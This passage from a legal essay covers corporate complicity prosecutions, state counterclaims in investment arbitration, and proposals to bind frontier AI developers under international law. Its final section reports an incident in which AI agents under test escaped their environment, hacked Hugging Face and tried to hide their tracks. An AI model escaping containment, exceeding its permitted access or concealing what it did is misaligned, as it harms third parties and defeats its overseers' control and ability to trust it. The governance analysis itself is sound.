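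TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* describes how slowly the investigation moved. Libyan victims testified in 2013 and 2015. In March 2016, dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged, reportedly showing that the regime had used the technology to track, arrest and torture opponents. In mid-2021, the judges brought preliminary charges of complicity in torture against the company, two executives and two employees. In November 2022, an appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but dropped those against the employees. The investigating judges also appointed a technical expert.

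TRIAL International's 2026 review lists an investigation of French businesses over torture in Libya as completed, and that investigation seems to be this one. The judges still have to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

Nexa Technologies, a successor to Amesys, is under investigation for selling a system called Cerebro to Egypt. FIDH dates the contract to 2014. Judges charged four of Nexa's managers in 2021 with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances, and the company about four months later. In December 2022 an appeal court quashed the charges, VOA Africa reported, but left the investigation open.

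These cases raise a difficulty that the Lafarge payments did not, because surveillance software has lawful uses and a seller can say that it expected the police to look for terrorists. Dumont cites the sale of computer technology at market rates as a typical case of "neutral conduct", meaning ordinary business that happens to help a criminal. The seller's argument is reasonable at the time of sale if the buyer has a decent record. It is much less persuasive if the buyer is a government already known for torturing dissidents, and weaker still if the seller stays on to train operators and install updates, because each visit is another chance to learn what the system is used for.

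The prosecution must also connect the software to the torture. Suppose police arrest a student, show her printed copies of her private emails and beat her until she names her friends. The emails suggest that the system led the police to her, but an informer might have given them her name first. Search logs would help settle this, but the government that carried out the torture usually holds them. The Libyan documents came to light only after Gaddafi fell, and no comparable change of government has opened Egypt's files.

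Prosecutors can avoid having to prove torture by charging the hacking itself. In February 2026 a court in Athens convicted four people, three of them executives of the spyware company Intellexa, of unlawfully accessing information systems and violating the privacy of communications. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) reports that they face up to eight years in prison, suspended while they appeal.

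### Years, penalties and who is convicted

The table leaves out the American guilty pleas.

| Case | Conduct ended | Latest stage | People convicted | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Anraat | 1988 | Convicted 2005, final in 2009 | 1 | Not prosecuted |
| Kouwenhoven | 2003 | Convicted of war crimes 2017, final in 2018 | 1 | Not prosecuted |
| Chiquita | 2004 | Trial verdict, 2025 | 7 | Cannot be prosecuted in Colombia |
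| Lafarge, terrorism financing | 2014 | Trial verdict 2026, under appeal | 8 | Convicted |
| Lundin Oil | 2003 | Judgment due February 2027 | None yet; 2 on trial | Faces a fine and confiscation |
| Amesys | 2011 | Investigation apparently completed | None | Under preliminary charges |

Kouwenhoven's first conviction, for breaking the embargo, came about three years after his conduct ended, but an appeal court overturned it. The convictions in the table took much longer. The quickest, Lafarge's, came almost twelve years after the payments ended. The Lundin judgment will come nearly 24 years after the fighting in question. After such long delays, executives have retired, companies have changed names or owners, and current shareholders may have had nothing to do with the crime. Lafarge now belongs to Holcim, a Swiss company that says it was not involved in the payments in Syria.

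The courts convicted seventeen people and one company. Only two individual traders, Van Anraat and Kouwenhoven, were convicted of complicity in an international crime, and prosecutors could tie both personally to the deliveries. None of these prosecutions has yet led to a company's conviction for such complicity. In the United States, by contrast, Lafarge and Chiquita pleaded guilty as companies, but no American court convicted their executives.

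Fines on companies are tiny relative to turnover. Lafarge had sales of about €12.8 billion in 2014, so its French fine for financing terrorism equals roughly 46 minutes of that year's sales, and only a fifth of what the company had paid the armed groups. The American penalty was between 4 and 5 per cent of annual sales, closer to the fines the European Commission imposes on cartels. Confiscation accounts for most of the American penalty and for nearly all of what Swedish prosecutors are seeking from Lundin's company. A state that wants such cases to affect a large company would therefore do better to let judges confiscate the proceeds than to raise a fixed maximum fine slightly.

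### Whether the trials deter

Campaigners and lawyers often assume that these trials change how companies behave, but the three cited here offer no evidence that a company has changed its conduct as a result. Anna Kiefer of Sherpa hopes that the Lafarge verdict will send "a strong message" to companies in conflict zones. Dumont calls the same judgment "a clear warning". When French judges charged Amesys and Nexa, an Amnesty International director quoted by SecurityWeek said almost the same about surveillance companies.

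These cases offer some evidence against the claim that prosecutions deter other companies. Lafarge was paying armed groups six years after Chiquita pleaded guilty in an American court to doing much the same. If FIDH has the date right, the contract with Egypt came while French judges were investigating the sale to Libya. Earlier proceedings failed to stop these two companies, but it is unclear how many others decided against similar deals, because such decisions seldom become public. Many multinationals left Syria as the war got worse, but the danger to their staff is enough to explain that.

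Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, and here the likelihood is low. According to Kiefer, the Paris court acknowledged that Lafarge's crimes would probably have stayed hidden without the work of campaigners and Syrian journalists. Even a well-publicised complaint may fail. French authorities dismissed one against several clothing companies over the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China.

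Prison is a more plausible deterrent than the fines because an executive can pass a fine on to shareholders but has to serve a sentence himself. Lafont spent about six weeks in prison even though his appeal was pending. His imprisonment may most strongly deter managers who are now deciding whether to approve a payment, provided that their lawyers tell them about it. The effect will be weaker if the appeal court overturns the verdict, and it does not extend to companies whose managers have all deliberately avoided learning where the money goes.

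## Duties on foreign investors and counterclaims in arbitration

A prosecutor has to establish jurisdiction over a company before a court will try it. In investment arbitration, the company submits to the tribunal voluntarily by suing the host state for damages, and the state can bring a counterclaim in the same proceedings. Some states have won tens of millions of dollars through such counterclaims, but they relied on national law or a contract.

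### How a company comes before arbitrators

In an investment treaty, states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for any investments the states take. Over 2,500 of these treaties are in force, according to *Explained*, by the climate think tank E3G. Most let investors enforce the promises themselves before a tribunal, usually of three arbitrators. Many tribunals work under the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body.

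If the host state withdrew Tarrow Local's licence after the shooting, Tarrow Mining could claim the value of the mine. Tarrow Mining is not a party to the treaty between its home state and the host state, but the treaty's arbitration clause works as a standing offer from each state to the other's investors. Tarrow Mining would accept that offer by filing its claim.

Investment arbitration is poorly suited to enforcing duties on foreign investors. States wrote investment treaties to attract foreign money, so most treaties detail the host state's duties to investors but hardly mention investors' own duties. Arbitrators can also hear only disputes that both sides have agreed to submit, and few investors would agree to be sued.

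Tarrow Mining's acceptance of arbitration may give the tribunal power to hear claims against it. If the states offered to arbitrate claims by either side, a company that accepts cannot keep the right to sue and refuse to be sued. But agreeing to arbitrate does not create a duty that the company could have breached. States could impose one without its consent, as the EU treaties do by prohibiting companies from fixing prices, but they would have to write it into a treaty.

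The commentary *Urbaser v Argentina* quotes Article 46 of the ICSID Convention, which limits counterclaims to those that arise directly from the subject of the dispute and fall within the parties' consent. A state therefore has to clear three hurdles:

1. **Consent.** The agreement to arbitrate must cover claims against the investor.
2. **Connection.** The counterclaim must be closely related to the investor's own claim.
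3. **Duty.** The investor must owe a duty under some law that the tribunal can apply.

### Urbaser v. Argentina

The Spanish company Urbaser and a public water consortium from Bilbao together owned about 47 per cent of AGBA, which held a 30-year concession for water and sewerage in a poor part of Greater Buenos Aires. AGBA fell far behind on its promise to extend the network. During the economic crisis of 2002, Argentina converted water tariffs from dollars to pesos and froze them. The province of Buenos Aires ended the concession in July 2006.

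The two shareholders started arbitration in 2007 under the investment treaty between Spain and Argentina. In 2013 Argentina counterclaimed, arguing that the shareholders' failure to invest had violated the human right to water. It asked for up to $191.75 million, their share of the investment that AGBA had not made. The tribunal issued its award on 8 December 2016, according to *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2018), a case summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

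The award, available from ICSID, first addresses consent. The shareholders said their boards had agreed to arbitrate only over damage to their own investments. The arbitrators replied that the treaty covers disputes "between a Party and an investor of the other Party" and allows arbitration "at the request of either party". The states had therefore offered to arbitrate claims by either side, and the investors could not accept that offer only for their own claims.

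In *Roussalis v. Romania* (2011), the tribunal refused to hear Romania's counterclaim because the treaty's arbitration clause covered only disputes about the host state's obligations.

The *Urbaser* tribunal readily found that Argentina's counterclaim was connected to the main claim. Both concerned the same investment in the same concession, and separate proceedings might have reached contradictory conclusions about it. The tribunal also found a legal link, because Argentina relied on a human right and not only on its own law. The earlier *Saluka* and *Paushok* tribunals had rejected counterclaims under domestic law because they lacked a close connection with the investor's claim. A state's counterclaim may therefore fail for lack of connection if it is based on national law, or because the investor has no such duty if it is based on international law.

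On duty, the investors argued that only states have human rights obligations. The arbitrators disagreed, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The investment treaty is part of international law as a whole, and it allows the tribunal to apply general principles of international law.
2. The treaty gives companies rights under international law, so it cannot assume that they are incapable of having duties.
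3. People can enjoy their rights only if private parties may not disregard them. Article 30 of the Universal Declaration denies any "State, group or person" a right to destroy the rights of others, and the covenant on economic and social rights has a similar clause.
4. Public and private parties alike are therefore obliged not to engage in activity aimed at destroying those rights.

This reasoning did not help Argentina, which complained that the companies had failed to provide a service. The tribunal distinguished a duty to abstain from harm, which can apply to private parties immediately, from a duty to perform a service. The duty to supply people with water belongs to the state. A company can take on that task by contract, but its obligation then comes from national law. The shareholders had no duty to supply water in Argentina before they entered the concession, and signing it did not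 give them a parallel duty under international law.

The arbitrators added that Argentina had not identified any rule entitling people without water to compensation from a company, and this alone was enough to defeat the counterclaim. The tribunal declared that Argentina had treated the investors unfairly while renegotiating the concession, but it awarded them no damages.

### Testing the tribunal's distinction

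The distinction between abstaining and performing is sensible, and the Guiding Principles draw a similar line between respecting rights and fulfilling them. But the legal basis for the duty to abstain is weak. Article 30 only rules out reading the Declaration as giving anyone a right to destroy other people's rights. Someone can lack a right under the Declaration to do something without international law forbidding it, since international law may leave the matter to national law. The tribunal also quoted Henkin's remark that the Declaration excludes "no company", but it did not consider the objection that the preamble leaves the creation of legal duties to states.

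Even if the duty exists, it covers only activity "aimed at" destroying rights. Guards who fire into a crowd in panic would fall outside it, because they are not trying to abolish anyone's right to life. Later in the award, the arbitrators referred more broadly to a prohibition on acts that violate human rights, but they did not identify another rule to support it.

The line between a duty to abstain and a duty to perform is also hard to draw in practice. The investors complained that the authorities had prevented AGBA from cutting off customers who did not pay. Disconnecting a household is an act, so a duty to abstain could forbid it. The tribunal quoted a UN committee's guidance that nobody may be deprived of a minimum essential amount of water. But a company that may not disconnect a household has to keep supplying it, perhaps without payment, which is in effect a duty to perform.

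A better test might be whether the company left people worse off than they would have been without it. A company that lets sewage leak into a village well clearly makes people worse off, even if it only neglected a pipe, while one that never builds a promised water main usually doesn't. AGBA is a harder case because its concession guaranteed exclusivity, and an exclusive supplier that fails to build can also keep others from building.

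A counterclaim over the shooting at Tarrow's mine would fit the tribunal's distinction between duties to abstain and duties to perform better than Argentina's did, because the villagers wanted the guards to refrain from firing. The host state would still have to show that Tarrow Mining, which brought the arbitration, was responsible for guards employed by Tarrow Local, and identify a rule requiring compensation. The tribunal's remarks about duties to abstain would not bind other arbitrators, and they were not needed to decide the case because Argentina had alleged a failure to perform.

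Winning the counterclaim might not help the villagers either. They would not be parties to the arbitration, so any money would go to the host state, which could keep it. The state also could not bring a counterclaim unless Tarrow Mining sued first.

### Aven v. Costa Rica

A second tribunal applied similar reasoning to the environment. David Aven and six other investors planned a tourism project on Costa Rica's Pacific coast and brought claims over the government's measures to protect the site. IISD's *Tribunal finds Costa Rica’s measures to protect the environment did not breach* (2018) reports that the tribunal dismissed the claims in September 2018 and awarded Costa Rica its arbitration costs.

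Costa Rica also counterclaimed for environmental damage. According to Wolters Kluwer's *David Aven v. Costa Rica*, the arbitrators cited *Urbaser* and held that investors operating internationally are no longer "immune from becoming subjects of international law", particularly on environmental matters. They accepted that they had jurisdiction over the counterclaim at first sight.

The tribunal found that at least part of the site contained wetlands, but Costa Rica still lost its counterclaim because it had not pleaded it properly (Mealey's, 2018). The *Urbaser* and *Aven* tribunals both declared that investors can have duties under international law, but neither ordered an investor to pay for breaching one.

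### Ecuador's oilfields and a gas field in Bangladesh

Ecuador did better by relying on its own law. Burlington, a subsidiary of the American company ConocoPhillips, started arbitration against Ecuador in 2008. Ecuador later took over Burlington's oilfields, and it counterclaimed for damage to the environment and to the fields' infrastructure.

The parties agreed during the case that the tribunal could decide the counterclaims, so consent was not a problem. Beregoi, a lawyer at Aceris Law, explains that in exchange Ecuador gave up its right to bring other counterclaims against Burlington and related companies elsewhere. International Arbitration's *Successful State Counterclaims in Investor-State Arbitration* (2017) reports that Ecuador sought $2.8 billion for breaches of its environmental law and of Burlington's contracts, and that the tribunal awarded Ecuador $41.7 million. On the same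 day, the tribunal ordered Ecuador to pay Burlington about $380 million for the expropriation, according to IISD's *ICSID tribunal awards roughly USD380 million in compensation for illegal expropriation* (2017).

The oil company Perenco brought a closely related case against Ecuador. Wolters Kluwer's *Perenco v Ecuador* explains that Perenco's contracts required it to comply with Ecuadorian law, including a constitutional rule of strict liability for environmental harm, which makes polluters pay even if they were careful. Ecuador counterclaimed for $2.5 billion. In September 2019 the tribunal awarded Ecuador $54 million and Perenco almost $449 million, according to IISD's *Substantial damages awarded to Perenco for FET breach and expropriation* (2019). The arbitrators took account of what Ecuador had already won from Burlington so that it would not be compensated twice for the same pollution.

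In both cases, the companies' duties came from national law and contracts, so the tribunals did not need international law to bind the companies. Arbitration gave the states a better chance of collecting the money. The ICSID Convention requires every member state to enforce the sums in an award as if its own courts had ordered them. A host state that won against Tarrow Mining could therefore pursue the company's assets in its home state, if that state was a member. Ecuador used a simpler method, subtracting what it was owed from what it had to pay. Oil & Gas Online's *ConocoPhillips And The Republic Of Ecuador Agree To Settlement Of ICSID Award* reports that ConocoPhillips settled for $337 million, which included an offset for the counterclaims.

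A more recent award arose from two explosions in 2005 at the Tengratila gas field in Bangladesh, where the Canadian company Niko was drilling. According to Prothom Alo's *Niko case*, Niko asked ICSID in 2010 to declare that it was not responsible. The state exploration company Bapex later brought its own claim there, and Bapex and the government together sought $1.014 billion.

BD24Live's *Bangladesh Awarded $42 Million in Compensation for Tengratila Explosion* reports that the chairman of the state oil company Petrobangla confirmed the final award of $42 million on 29 January 2026. Of this, $40 million was for burned gas and only $2 million for environmental and other damage. Aceris Law's *Environmental Liability in International Arbitration* (2026) explains that the tribunal found that Niko breached its contractual duties only in relation to the first blowout, and limited compensation to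 direct loss. The award therefore enforces Niko's promises to its business partner, not a treaty duty.

| Case | Source of the alleged duty | Amount sought | Amount awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urbaser* | Human right to water | Up to $191.75 million | Nothing | 0% |
| *Burlington* | Ecuadorian law and contracts | $2.8 billion | $41.7 million | 1.5% |
| *Perenco* | Ecuadorian law, through contracts | $2.5 billion | $54 million | 2.2% |
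| *Niko* | Joint venture agreement | $1.014 billion | $42 million | 4.1% |

Counterclaims have not put Ecuador on an equal footing with the two companies in arbitration. The tribunals ordered Ecuador to pay the companies about $829 million and the companies to pay Ecuador about $96 million. The low percentages do not prove that tribunals undervalue environmental damage, since a state may ask for far more than it can prove.

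### Treaties that name investors' duties

The *Urbaser* tribunal found nothing in the treaty between Spain and Argentina that required investors to supply water. States can write duties for investors into a treaty, and several recent texts do so.

| Text | Wording | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco–Nigeria investment treaty | Investors "shall uphold human rights in the host state" | Civil liability in the home state's courts for serious harm | Signed in December 2016; not in force at the end of 2024 |
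| Investment protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area | "Shall" for duties on human rights, labour and the environment, among others | Depends partly on rules for disputes that states left to a later annex | Adopted in February 2023; not in force at the end of 2024 |
| Dutch model investment treaty | "Shall" for obeying the host state's law; international standards are voluntary | Liability under the home state's rules on jurisdiction; possible reduction of the investor's compensation | A template from 2019, which binds nobody until states use it in a treaty |

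The Morocco–Nigeria text comes closest to a direct obligation, because it addresses investors themselves and does not rely on a national statute to create the duty. But the word "uphold" is vague. It plainly forbids shooting protesters, but a tribunal might also read it as requiring a company to help fulfil rights. That reading would raise again the question of who should build the clinic near Tarrow's mine.

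Its clause on liability would be more useful to the villagers. It allows investors to be sued in their home state for "acts or decisions" about the investment that lead to significant damage, injury or death in the host state. A decision at Tarrow Mining's headquarters to save money on training the guards could qualify. The villagers could sue without waiting for an arbitration, and any damages would go to them.

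The Dutch model mainly reduces the compensation an investor can win. Arbitrators calculating the amount are expected to consider whether the investor failed to meet its commitments under the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. If Tarrow Mining's claim over the licence is worth $100 million and the tribunal deducts $30 million because the company ignored the risk from its guards, the host state saves that money, but the villagers receive nothing. The deduction also applies only to companies that sue and win.

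All three texts leave older treaties unchanged. E3G points out that renegotiating or ending so many treaties takes a lot of administrative work, and that many contain sunset clauses, which protect existing investments for years after a treaty ends. States can cancel the effect of these clauses by ending a treaty by mutual agreement. The draft UN treaty on business and human rights would require states only to interpret existing investment agreements consistently with their human rights obligations.

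### The UN's work on counterclaim rules

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has a working group on reforming investor-state arbitration. UNCITRAL (2026) traces the proposals for rules on counterclaims to the group's early discussions of how to improve procedure. *Counterclaims in Investment Arbitration* (De Luca and Baltag, 2021) described the talks as still deadlocked to some extent, and the UN secretariat had been unable to present a coherent set of draft rules.

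States moved closer together at a session in January 2026, when they agreed on a broad scope for counterclaims, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026). They also confirmed that the procedural rules would form a protocol to a larger package of reforms. *Time, Form, and Coalitions*, an assessment from Columbia University's centre on investment (CCSI), calls the session a "modest but revealing step".

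*From Shield to Reciprocity* (Wolters Kluwer) says recent critics have viewed Draft Provision 10 as a technical solution to the jurisdictional problems of counterclaims. *Roussalis* shows that these problems are real, and a clear rule on consent would spare states from arguing over the wording of each treaty. But a successful counterclaim also requires a duty that the investor has breached, and a rule allowing counterclaims does not create one. Under most existing treaties, Argentina would still lose its counterclaim on the human right to water, and states would still do best by relying on their own environmental law.

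Another dispute concerns security for costs, which is money a party deposits in case it loses and has to pay the other side's legal expenses. Many states want tribunals to be able to require it from investors. According to CCSI, some delegations saw "no principled reason" to treat counterclaims differently and proposed in September 2025 that states bringing them should also have to provide security. CCSI opposed the proposal.

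An investor can sue through a company with few assets and leave the state to pay its own legal bills, whereas a state cannot go into liquidation. States do sometimes refuse to pay, but requiring a deposit from them could stop a poor host state from bringing a good counterclaim.

The working group has not finished, and in July 2025 UNCITRAL recommended extra meeting time for it in 2026 and 2027. Once states agree on the protocol, they will still have to join it. It could change an existing investment treaty only between states that had both joined, so the host state could normally use the new rules against Tarrow Mining only if the company's home state had accepted them too.

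## Whether frontier AI developers could be bound directly

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. National law may protect people less well against these companies than against a mining group. Tarrow Mining needs a mine in the host state before it can harm anyone there, and the host state can withdraw its licence. But an AI model that a company tests in California can damage computers in a country where the company has no property or licence.

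### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only law above the national level that places AI safety duties directly on developers. It is a regulation, a kind of EU law that applies to companies without needing a national statute, and it covers American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe.

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. If a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risks", Article 55 also requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking among these risks.

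The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can impose fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches. The percentage is less than a third of the maximum in EU competition law, so a company with many European customers may fear losing the market more than paying the fine.

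The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that the Office had about 125 staff and that the EU had sent over 30 requests. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the Office far too small for the risks.

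Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta did not. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it does in some other way.

### The Council of Europe convention

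The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and states outside Europe can join. The convention binds states. Each party must apply it to its own public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or address the risks they create through "other appropriate measures".

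Parties announce their choice in a declaration. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act, but its declaration mentions only companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, which leaves out a company that is still testing a model in its own laboratory.

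The convention generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, but it still covers testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This rule is sensible because it depends on how dangerous a test is rather than on whether it goes wrong.

By late October 2026, the EU and twenty states had signed the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. More than two years after its adoption, the convention did not yet bind anyone, and even in force it would bind companies only indirectly.

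### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to supervise the rest. The controls are meant partly to ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.

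The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's text, which also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

A promise of this kind can still have legal effects. If a company falsely tells customers that outsiders audit its controls, an American consumer protection authority might sue it for deception. The duty would come from consumer law, and the company could avoid it by promising less.

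### What the UN expects of AI companies

The Guiding Principles already apply to every company, including AI developers. The UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech project, which began in 2019, advises technology companies on how to carry them out. It asks developers to look for harm to people throughout the design, sale and use of their products. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of five independent experts, has applied the same principles to the states and companies that buy and deploy AI systems.

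Before testing how well its models can hack, a company doing due diligence would ask whose computers the models could reach if the test environment failed, and would strengthen that environment. This is good advice, but no UN body can enforce it. The Guiding Principles also recommend consulting the people at risk, which is much harder here than at Tarrow's mine because almost anyone with a computer on the internet could be at risk.

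### Whom the proposed AI treaties would bind

Published proposals for an AI treaty mostly leave the regulation of companies to states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, if their regulation of AI met agreed standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, so a developer would lose access to those markets if its government's regulation fell short.

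The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and verify that its members complied. The agreement would bind companies through their governments.

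*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single international institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Taking frontier development away from private companies goes much further than placing duties on them, but states would again have to enforce the ban.

### Three model clauses

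The following simplified clauses show what each method would require. All three would need a definition of a frontier model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but any fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to do more with less computing power.

The tribunal clause places a duty on developers and lets an international court judge them:

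1. A developer must take all reasonable measures to keep a frontier model from entering other people's computer systems without permission, including while it trains or tests the model.
2. A developer that breaches paragraph 1 must compensate those harmed, whether or not it intended the harm.
3. Anyone harmed, and any state party, may bring a claim before the Tribunal if the developer has its seat in a state party or the harm occurred in one.
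4. Each party must enforce the Tribunal's orders like final judgments of its own courts.

The licensing clause places every duty on states:

1. Each party must forbid developers under its jurisdiction to train or test a frontier model without a licence.
2. The licence must require secure test environments, continuous monitoring and prompt reports of serious incidents.
3. Each party must punish breaches with effective penalties, including suspension of the licence.
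4. A committee of independent experts reviews each party's performance and publishes its findings.

The regulator clause gives several states a shared enforcer:

1. A developer must follow the Authority's rules on containing, testing and monitoring frontier models.
2. The Authority may inspect a developer's premises, models and records, suspend a test, and fine the developer up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.
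3. These powers cover any developer that trains, tests or sells a frontier model in a state party, or whose model enters a computer system there without permission.
4. Each party must collect the Authority's fines and close its market to a developer that disobeys. The developer may appeal to a court.

| | Tribunal clause | Licensing clause | Regulator clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | States accept claims that they cannot block against their own developers | States keep control of every decision about a particular company | States give an outside body power to inspect and fine their developers |
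| Speed | Slow to set up, then probably years for each case | Depends on each parliament; a national authority could then act within days | Slow to set up, but could then suspend a test within days |
| Enforcement | Compensation, which national courts collect | National penalties for companies; public criticism for states | Fines, orders to stop and exclusion from the parties' markets |
| Coverage | Developers based in a party, or that caused harm there | Developers under a party's jurisdiction | Developers based in a party, or that sell or cause harm there |

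The licensing clause is the easiest for states to accept, which is why they chose that method for bribery. It also has the same weakness, since a government could license every applicant and never suspend a licence.

Two delays limit how quickly international law could constrain AI developers. First, states have to agree, and the Geneva talks on business and human rights have gone on since 2014 without producing a treaty. Even the EU, which already had a shared parliament and an enforcer, took more than five years from the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act to the start of enforcement against model providers. Second, responding to a breach takes time. The *Google Shopping* case lasted almost fourteen years, while an AI model may be obsolete within a year, so the power to suspend a test immediately matters more here than a large fine much later.

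### The case for direct duties

Direct duties may work better for frontier AI developers than under the Norms, partly because these developers are few and do similar things. Vázquez thought states might accept a short list of duties. A treaty could place such a list on perhaps a dozen companies, and an inspector could learn how each one works.

Having only a small number of companies to regulate also makes national regulation easier. If most of them are based in the United States and China, a good statute in each country would cover most of the danger without an international regulator, provided both governments pass and enforce their statutes. The number of companies may also grow if frontier models become cheaper to build.

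Another argument for binding developers directly is that the effects of their systems cross borders. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one) from several organisations have attacked American, Australian and European websites. The Australian and European governments have an interest in how a test in California is run, but they have no say in Californian law.

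Those governments can already prosecute hacking that affects computers on their territory. The UN Convention against Cybercrime would also require its parties to make companies liable for illegal access to computers. But that offence requires intent, which a developer usually lacks if its model escapes by accident. A treaty duty to contain models would therefore add to the existing rules on hacking.

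Supporters also argue that governments are tempted to favour their own developers, and that a body outside the home state would have less reason to be lenient. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in July 2026, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. His administration's accord with the developers relies on what he called self-policing.

The American record is mixed, however. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the controls effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen security. No other government could have done this so quickly. The better argument for an outside body is that it could act when the home state chose not to, but a state that wants to keep that choice is unlikely to join the treaty.

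Finally, some developers are asking for restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. The main business federations, by contrast, campaigned against the Norms.

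A company racing its competitors has good reason to want a rule that binds them too, so these statements may well be sincere. But none of the four men agreed, by making them, to an international body that could fine his company. Support for rules in general often weakens once someone proposes a particular rule. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code shows that developers disagree even about voluntary standards.

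### The case against direct duties

The main objection is political. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, and if either stayed out of a treaty, some of the most capable models would not be covered. To join, each would have to let foreigners inspect technology that it considers vital to its security. Neither has ratified even the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which requires much less.

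A smaller group of states could start without them, as the EU did, and make access to their market conditional on obeying the rules. This works less well for AI safety than for competition, because a developer can test a model for months before it sells anything in Europe. The home state can also limit what foreign regulators see. After the American export controls, the EU waited months for access to test Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

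Opponents can also say that the worst harms from AI are still predictions. States banned war crimes and slavery after seeing people suffer from them, and adopted the oil pollution convention after a tanker broke up off the English coast in 1967. Nobody has yet seen an AI model cause a catastrophe, so a treaty might forbid the wrong things or hold back useful research.

States have previously regulated a dangerous technology early in its development. The Paris Convention of 1960 made operators of nuclear installations, including companies, liable for accidents without proof of fault, decades before the Chernobyl disaster. In return, it capped what they had to pay, so the convention protected a young industry as well as potential victims. AI developers might accept a similar bargain, though a cap would leave victims of a very large accident without full compensation.

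The objection does weaken the case for the tribunal clause. A court that awards compensation can do little about a harm so large that no company could pay for it. For such harms, a duty is useful only if someone can enforce it before the harm occurs, which is a reason to prefer licensing or inspection.

A further obstacle is that a developer's offices, staff and data centres are mostly in its home state, where a foreign tribunal cannot seize assets. Other states could partly overcome this by excluding the developer from their markets, since a developer with many customers abroad would lose income even where it owns no buildings. For compensation, states could copy the ICSID Convention's rule on enforcing awards, but the home state would still have to join the treaty. If only European states accepted the rule, it could not be used to seize a data centre in Texas.

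### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the capabilities of two AI models, agents running on them escaped the test environment and reached the internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, about 700 agents hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. They were apparently still trying to complete the test.

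#### Who owed what duty

OpenAI probably owed Hugging Face no duty under general international law, because none of the few customary norms that bind private parties prohibits hacking. The United States must not knowingly let people use its territory to injure other states, but nothing suggests that the government knew of the attack in advance, and the main victim was American.

The AI Act is more promising, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that are still in testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament conclude that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act regulates products and focuses on when a company puts one on the market.

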